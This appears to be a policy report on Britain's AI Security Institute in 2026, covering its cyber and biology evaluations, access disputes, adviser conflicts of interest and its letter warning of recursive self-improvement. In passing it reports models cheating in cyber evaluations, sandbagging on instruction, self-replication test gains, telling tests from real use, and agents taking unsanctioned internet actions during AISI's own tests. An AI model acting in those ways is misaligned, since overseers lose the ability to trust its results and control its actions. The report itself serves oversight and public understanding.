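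Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's security, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. His agency told organisations to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for about two weeks.

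### The Frontier AI Trends Report and what changed afterwards

The Trends Report was AISI's first public analysis of its results over time. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so its numbers are best read as measurements from late 2025.

Models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete alone, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

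In biology and chemistry, models scored up to 60% above the expert baseline on open-ended questions. Novices who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with novices who had only the internet. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.8 to 7.9, but even the low end is a large effect. Models still struggled with some practical work, such as designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

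Safeguards had improved unevenly. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The findings on loss of control were more reassuring, though not entirely. AISI had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate itself or to "sandbag", which means deliberately underperforming in a test. But success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and some models could sandbag when AISI told them to.

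Some of these numbers were soon out of date. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time from eight months to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. The ministers' April letter simplified AISI's finding to "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". AISI had measured only the length of certain cyber tasks under a fixed token limit, and did not claim that models were improving at everything at that rate.

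The lead of closed models over open-weight ones also shrank. The Trends Report put the general gap at four to eight months, based on external data. In July 2026 AISI ran its own tests of cyber ability and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The short gap limits what a voluntary agreement can achieve. AISI may help a developer strengthen the safeguards on a closed model, but within a year anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027.

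The reassurance about spontaneous behaviour also looks weaker since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inflates a model's score and sandbagging lowers it, so testers have to read what the model did instead of relying on the score alone.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small set of approved partners, and AISI was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra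 before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

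An anonymous British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said AISI continued to work closely with the American government and both companies.

The request may explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but nobody has established that it does. De Zoete's letter mentioned only Anthropic's restriction. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That suggests the government already had some say over who received it.

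The reported request was for a delay, not a permanent ban. If the Americans had finished with GPT-6 Astra first, this may explain how AISI could test it before release under a policy that supposedly covered every new model. But a delay can still shut AISI out, because the American framework allows a review of up to 30 days. If a developer releases its model soon afterwards, British testers may have only a few days or none.

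On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Reuters, whose version of the story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), had received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. In a speech the next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, but did not explain why access had stopped or on what terms it had returned. He mentioned Gemini 4 Argon, but that is a Google model, and Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's work on the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra in November is clearer evidence that at least OpenAI was sharing new models again.

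Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer, because the date of the White House request is not public and AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story. AISI continued at least some of its work, publishing its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

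Another government could apparently interrupt AISI's access even if neither company wanted to end it, and a British legal right of access would bind developers but not the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI do more work that doesn't need early access, such as setting requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This work would be useful, but ministers could not have learned from it in April what Mythos Preview could do to a company network.

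### Testing with other countries

A minister told the Lords in a debate that AISI has coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Governments launched the network as a group of AI safety institutes. The newer name fits its work, which is mostly measurement.

Institutes need to cooperate on measurement because two of them can test the same model and get different scores if they use different instructions, tools or token limits. In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul to continue agreeing on good practice. A small institute can learn from such exercises without building every test itself. Membership does not entitle an institute to see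 an unreleased model. The United States was already a member when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from Britain.

Britain's arrangement with the American institute goes further. In April 2024 the two agreed to test models together, and that autumn and winter they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The cooperation continued after both institutes changed their names, and NIST credits the joint research with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

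In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading American closed models. No developer had to grant them access, so a dispute over access is less likely to disrupt this kind of joint work. It also covers models that no British or American agreement with a developer would reach.

### Who oversees the tester?

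In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during AISI's own cyber evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team discovered the problem and that staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI acknowledged that it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was common in such tests, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so general security monitoring caught the activity after it had begun. AISI said it would now require a justification for internet access, add live monitoring and check that each task could be solved in the way its designers intended. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

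AISI also said it intended to work on an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR knows the subject well, but the scope of the review was still undecided when AISI announced it, and METR cannot order AISI to change anything. Britain also has no frontier AI regulator that could inspect AISI's tests. AISI is therefore in much the same position as the developers it examines, in that it found its own failure, chose to disclose it and invited an outsider to look.

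Developers could punish a careless tester by withdrawing access, but they might do the same to a tester who was merely inconvenient. Formal accountability runs through Cabinet Office ministers to Parliament, where MPs had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. On 7 September 2026 Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so the delay does not suggest that AISI was avoiding questions about the July tests.

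## Which outside experts work for governments, and how independent are they?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, but several people who have run it used to work for the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, once led the governance team at OpenAI. According to AISI, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Governments recruit such people because few others know how to test a frontier model, but these testers might go easy on a former employer or on a company that could hire them next.

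### How experts get in

Governments would probably have hired very few of these experts through normal civil service recruitment. They pay mostly by rank, whereas AI companies bid against one another for particular researchers. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, writes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more. Many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint.

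The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, also had little time to recruit. It published its progress report in September 2023, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, and an open competition for a permanent post can easily take longer than that. A permanent post might also have forced a professor to leave a university or an investor to leave a fund.

The Frontier AI Taskforce therefore brought in outside experts in several ways, most of which let them keep some connection to their other work. The examples below come from its report and AISI's website.

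| Route | Example | Outside tie |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI | Past employer, and perhaps a future one |
| Part-time academic post | Yarin Gal, research director, who remained an associate professor at Oxford | University |
| Secondment | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from the Collective Intelligence Project | The organisation they would return to |
| Appointed chair | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor | Investments and business contacts |
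| Advisory board | Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal | Main job |
| Research grant | Outside teams that share more than £15 million from AISI | AISI's money |

The Collective Intelligence Project is a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology, so these secondees had no AI company to go back to. Direct hiring soon became a major way to bring in experts. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* said that 23 new researchers had joined since October 2023.

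Grant recipients that take no money from AI companies are independent of those companies, but a laboratory that hopes for another AISI grant has a reason to avoid criticising AISI.

### The taskforce's advisers

The taskforce's advisory board had seven initial members. Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Three members worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, joined to advise on the use of AI in front-line services. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was vice-chair. He was also the prime minister's joint representative for the Bletchley summit and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention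 Agency, a public research funder.

None of the seven worked for a frontier developer at the time, but some had indirect links. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI, and one of the taskforce's partners was ARC Evals, the evaluation arm of a research centre he had co-founded. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is now called METR, which AISI wanted to involve in reviewing AISI's failed cyber tests in 2026. Few organisations could do this work in 2023, so the taskforce would have had trouble finding a competent partner without such links.

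Hogarth and Clifford were both investors in technology companies, whose value can change with government policy. The taskforce's report said that all appointments would follow the normal conflict-of-interest policy of its parent department, DSIT, and the business appointment rules, which cover the jobs people take after they leave government. It did not list either man's investments or say what DSIT had asked him to sell or stay out of.

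Clifford, who had advised two prime ministers, accepted a job at Anthropic in 2026. Such moves make people ask whether an adviser had a future employer in mind, and the public can judge that only if it knows when the job talks began and what the adviser was working on. The move alone does not show that Clifford ever favoured the company.

Hogarth showed a different kind of independence when he publicly warned about the July 2026 reorganisation, which a career official could hardly have done. Someone who can return to a business career may be closer to industry than an official, but also freer to disagree with ministers.

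### Three heads of CAISI in four months

The American government was much less willing to hire from a developer. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and before that had led the Energy Department's Office of Science.

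Fall resigned in July after three months. As Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports, an official said the department had always seen his appointment as temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one. Raman had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

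Neither Fall nor Raman came from a frontier developer, so CAISI's leadership arguably became more independent of the industry. But CAISI had lost a head who had worked at two of the companies it tests, and its budget of about $10 million a year made it hard to buy that knowledge of the companies elsewhere.

Conflicts of interest were also probably not the White House's main concern. The administration clashed with Anthropic several times in 2026, and weeks before Burns left, Trump appointed people who were still running AI companies to his science council.

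### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists of volunteers from outside the federal government who advise the president but have no power to make decisions. Trump re-established it in January 2025 to promote American innovation and competitiveness. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), it would have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government.

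Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* gives the full list, which breaks down roughly as follows:

- **AI models, chips and computing:** Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), and Michael Dell (Dell Technologies)
- **Venture capital:** Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) and David Friedberg
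- **Nuclear and fusion energy:** Jacob DeWitte (Oklo) and Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems)
- **Cryptocurrency:** Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase)
- **University research:** John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara

The co-chairs are David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. OpenAI and Anthropic have no seat.

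Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that President Trump's council had almost no university scientists. According to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, 20 of the 30 members of President Biden's council belonged to the national academies of sciences, engineering and medicine, and 14 were women, compared with two of Trump's 13. The headline is unfair to Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in physics, and to Su and Mumgaard, who have doctorates. Su also served on Biden's council, so Trump's was not the first to include a chip executive.

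Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists made a more serious criticism, telling the magazine C&EN that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would discuss. Huang is an obvious example, because US chip export rules determine where Nvidia can sell its products.

A council on competitiveness needs people who know how to build chips and data centres, and their investments do not always predict their opinions. In September 2026 Sacks supported the warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the idea of slowing AI development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). But he also told the companies that they needed nobody else's permission to slow down, which would leave the decision to them. Thirteen people with these backgrounds may give good advice on how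 to stay ahead of China, but they are an odd choice to advise on whether Google or Meta should have to delay a model.

### What regulatory capture means

Critics of such arrangements often speak of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest as a result of an industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not capture when a minister adopts a good rule at a company's suggestion or makes a bad rule without any industry influence.

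The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account dealt with established companies that used strict rules to keep out competitors. The definition Wei and colleagues use also covers companies that persuade a government to weaken or drop a rule.

Regulatory capture can begin when policymakers know little about a technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how they turn to people who know more, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. AISI has its own tests, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

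Companies can also gain influence when people move between government and industry. Officials may hesitate to upset a company they hope to join, and companies hire former officials for their contacts. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for it to receive an exemption in the EU's AI Act.

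Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them.

Companies can also influence which problems officials consider. A developer that publishes a safety framework before any law exists gives legislators a convenient model to copy. The framework may be a good one, but the developer will have chosen which dangers it covers.

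### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. Most worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staff, four worked in Europe, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The lead interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

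Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence on academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors.

These numbers show how many experts were worried about each mechanism, not how well the mechanisms worked. The table may have prompted some answers, and the study included no one from the developers, so it probably missed the best defence of them. Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews also took place before Trump's return to office and the American testing order of June 2026.

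In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them. Ten involved people moving between public office and companies (six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France). In four of the ten, two in Britain and two in the United States, officials owned part of a company while in office.

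The individual cases are worth knowing about, but the total is hard to interpret. Birhane and colleagues' list includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious without involving any influence on a regulator. They took 25 of the 100 articles from a collection they had compiled about regulation and capture. The two people who labelled each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call capture an emergency, but they also say their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

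Both studies look only at corporate influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that other groups could capture a central AI regulator just as easily, because AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and many others. For example, a medical association on an AI board might well oppose a diagnostic tool that outperformed its members. That risk is a reason to examine every adviser's interests, though technology companies have so far had much better access than the other groups.

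### The case for hiring insiders

A government that refused to hire anyone from a developer would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would also be less able to check what developers told it. In mid-2023 DSIT had one frontier AI researcher. Without its later hires, officials would have had to rely largely on the companies' own test results, and that reliance is one way capture happens. Hiring insiders makes government less dependent on companies for information, but it also creates more career ties between them.

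The exchange seems especially worthwhile for testing. Someone who has built a model's safeguards has a good idea where to look for weaknesses, and can tell when a company's explanation for a bad result is implausible. Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture, but accept that industry's involvement in policy is inevitable and often desirable.

Past employment is also a poor guide to people's views. Heidy Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of the programming model Codex at OpenAI, then worked with the taskforce in 2023 and later criticised AISI's closeness to industry.

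A former employee with no shares and no plan to return is a smaller risk than an adviser who still owns part of a company. According to the Post, the White House treated the former employee as the greater risk when it removed Burns for a past job but appointed chief executives to its science council.

The Bloomberg column in Mint argued that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest. That is true of the institute, which sells nothing, but individual staff could still have them. Staff have also signed strict non-disclosure agreements and voice their worries about new models only in private. Developers would be unlikely to share their secrets without such agreements, but the public may therefore never learn that a tester disagreed with a published finding.

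### Declarations, recusal, divestment and waiting periods

Governments usually start by asking advisers to declare their interests. An adviser with a conflict may then have to stay out of certain decisions (recusal) or sell the investment that causes it (divestment). A cooling-off period makes people wait before taking a related job in industry.

A declaration of interests helps only if the reviewer understands it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to review conflicts there as rigorously as in older fields. Recusal works well for an adviser with one narrow interest, but Huang could hardly discuss AI policy without affecting Nvidia. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so an AISI chair who stayed out of every decision about one of them would miss a large part of the job.

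Divestment removes the financial interest, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the America First Policy Institute says divestment rules put off recruits. A long cooling-off period would make a future job in industry less tempting, but it would also deter researchers from joining the government, because knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date within months and a year away could damage a career.

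Outsiders also need to know whether officials apply these rules. The taskforce's report named DSIT's policies but didn't describe how the department used them, and AISI's web page about its leaders lists their former employers but not their investments. Neither document is a register of interests, and a department may publish the details elsewhere. A single public list of each adviser's holdings, sales and recusals would be more useful.

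Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency would be enough. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a summary of the study by Birhane and colleagues, recommends binding rules for contacts between government and industry, based on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Wei and colleagues also suggest better pay and careers in government. That would cost more than a register, but officials who can afford to stay in government have less reason to please a future employer.

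### Who is missing?

Trump's executive order on PCAST says members "shall have diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The first 13 members include no economist or social scientist, and nobody from a consumer group or trade union. The British taskforce's board was more varied, because it had a GP, but it had no social scientist or civil rights specialist. In June 2026 AISI described its board only as leaders in national security and machine learning.

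Deciding which dangers to test for, and how much risk the public should accept, is only partly a technical matter. Specialists in cyber-attacks will naturally notice cyber-attacks first. People who have lost a job or a benefit payment because of an AI system could help with these decisions, though they would not improve tests of whether a model can break into a company network. The taskforce asked its two secondees to help develop evaluations of AI's effects on society, but ministers later removed bias from AISI's work.

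Companies tend to reach policymakers early. According to one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with the industry. The same expert thought the period before drafting begins was probably the most important, because that is when officials decide what the law will look like. Wei and colleagues admit that consulting more widely at that point could slow policy down while the technology moves quickly. An advisory board would be an easier place to start. Through it, a patients' group or a trade union could help AISI choose its priorities without seeing classified results.

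## What happens when scientific advisers warn of danger?

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the two directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. No law required him to reply to the letter, read it to MPs or publish it.

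### The warning

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) carries the names of Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Self (2026) quotes its main passages in *Burnham*, an article for Politics.co.uk. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They warned that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

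In the last of these claims, De Zoete and Burnikell reported only that nobody had reliably shown the techniques would work, not that they would fail.

They described themselves as "highly uncertain" about the overall conclusion, and about whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each system would build a better successor, which would then do the same. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun.

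Some coverage made AISI sound more certain than it was. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, attributed to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Byrne's transcript of the exchange, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), shows that Burnham made that remark himself, between two quotations from the letter.

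### What the evidence can support

AISI based its warning on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet seen new models developed fully autonomously.

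OpenAI's figures also support this. On average, each of its researchers directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work per day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These numbers show that the companies use AI heavily, but not how much this speeds up research. An agent can spend a working day on an experiment that fails or was unnecessary. The developers also produced many of the figures themselves, a weakness AISI acknowledged.

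Earlier that month, the non-profit evaluator METR had tried to measure the effect on progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The range was 1.3 to three times as fast. Even the low end is an acceleration, but the difference between the low and high ends matters a lot to a government deciding how quickly to act. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted part of the report.

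ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traced the prime minister's warning to AISI's finding that models could complete increasingly long cyber tasks. That trend is better documented, but it is only indirect evidence of how well AI can do research. Breaking into a network has a clear end point, whereas a researcher often has to decide what an ambiguous result means. Inc. Russia lists AI's difficulty with ambiguous results, shortages of computing power and a lack of new training data among the things that could slow progress.

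De Zoete and Burnikell's concern applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems do some of the checking. Those systems could miss an error that then affects the next generation of models, including the ones used for checking. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so a government that tests models shortly before launch could learn about the problem late.

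### Burnham's response

Burnham was making his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the prime minister on any subject. He told its members that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails:

- People should stay in control of AI systems, and be able to tell when one is going wrong and intervene.
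- Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps while working inside the companies.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these is yet a legal duty for developers in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether the companies would accept them, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the companies and that even people inside them were worried and thought intervention was needed. Developers had therefore supplied some of the evidence for AISI's warning and some of the encouragement to act on it. Their commercial interests make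 that awkward, though it is hard to see how calling for outside checks on their own work would serve those interests.

The main change inside government was a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions normally bind the whole government. This one could settle a dispute over AI between, say, the Treasury and the Home Office, which neither AISI nor the AI minister can do. But it has no more power over developers than its members already have as ministers.

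Burnham's most ambitious plan is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes G20 leaders will sign at their summit in Manchester during Britain's 2027 presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after AISI wrote its letter. Burnham told MPs that waiting until then would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

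The G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, contrasted Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who had dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong and smart president. An accord that the United States and China could both sign might have to be quite vague.

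King Charles was to hold a session on AI principles at the palace on Friday 4 December, following discussions at Ditchley Park, a country house used for policy conferences. AISI promised to publish details of new technical standards before the G20 met in Miami later that month. Inc. Russia reports that the draft standards would be voluntary and cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

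In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the practices it thought most urgent and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. By the end of November, AISI's warning had become more alarming, but the remedy was still voluntary.

### The letter or the cyberattack?

Days before AISI wrote to Burnham, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, led the government to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he said payments were continuing and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. Investigators had not established who was responsible.

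The DWP attack and the letter concern different dangers. In the attack, people apparently misused AI against a government computer system, while De Zoete and Burnikell were mainly worried about AI research inside the companies. A ministry could have perfect cyber defences and still be unprepared for a model that its developer could not control, and the attack provides almost no evidence about whether such a model is coming.

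The attack produced more concrete measures than AISI's main concern, which the government is addressing with a committee, some principles and draft standards. After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and asked for an expert-led review at the DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Ministers would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to promise a review of whether its rules should cover government services. The Week reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks.

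Burnham's interest in AI safety also began before either event. He had told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would work towards standards for the most capable systems, and in mid-November Byrne's committee published a report with many of the same principles. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget had already put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

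That sequence suggests the letter did not change Burnham's mind overnight. He told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and 10 Downing Street mentioned conversations with AISI over the previous few days, so he probably knew roughly what its directors would write. The letter may have helped him mainly by letting him publicly cite government scientists for a position he was already moving towards, and the attack then gave MPs a reason to listen.

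Burnham also told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may reflect more attacks, but he gave no breakdown, and organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI and report it. The same day, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. He had spoken to Burnham two days earlier, though no evidence links the conversation to the decision.

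### Who has to answer?

AISI's letter had an effect because a prime minister chose to use it. Other scientific advisers have different ways to raise concerns with government, and a few of these require someone to respond.

| Advice | Who receives it | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's letter | Prime minister | Nothing |
| Government chief scientific adviser | Prime minister and cabinet | Explain decisions that depart from the advice, under the government's own principles |
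| Commons select committee report | Government | Reply, by convention within two months |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the public | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | Nothing beyond discussing its findings |
| EU scientific panel's qualified alert | European Commission | Inform member states if it uses its powers |

The chief scientific adviser is the most senior scientist in the British government and runs GO-Science, the office that defined frontier AI for ministers in 2023. GO-Science was part of DSIT until July 2026. Its head advises the prime minister and the whole cabinet, so the post never depended on DSIT for access to them, but it does depend on a host department for staff and money.

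In an emergency, the chief scientific adviser usually chairs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings outside experts together to advise ministers, but ministers can reject its advice. In September 2020, SAGE listed a short lockdown first among the Covid-19 measures that ministers should consider introducing at once. The government chose milder restrictions and did not announce a national lockdown for England until almost six weeks later. It published the advice in the meantime, so the public could at least see that ministers had taken a different course.

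The British government wrote rules in 2010 for ministers who disagree with independent scientific advisers, after a home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chair of its drugs advisory council, for publicly criticising drugs policy. Under the rules, ministers should represent the evidence accurately and explain their decisions publicly, particularly when these go against scientific advice. No court enforces the rules, and it is unclear how far they protect AISI's scientists, who are civil servants and so have less freedom than Nutt had to criticise a minister.

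Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires an independent committee to report to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must publish a response by 15 October. Ministers can reject the committee's recommendations, but they have to do so in public. A similar duty to respond to AISI's most serious warnings would leave decisions with ministers while preventing a future prime minister from leaving a letter like this one unanswered. It might also make AISI more cautious about what it put in writing.

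### Two international reports

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific report that governments backed at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. The second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The experts have full control of the text.

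In the 2026 edition, the experts concluded that models had kept improving, particularly at mathematics, programming and working autonomously, but still failed unpredictably at some simple tasks. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

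An annual report on this subject can quickly fall out of date. The 2026 International AI Safety Report appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos and nine months before AISI's letter. The shorter updates that Bengio's team began publishing between editions in October 2025 help keep it current.

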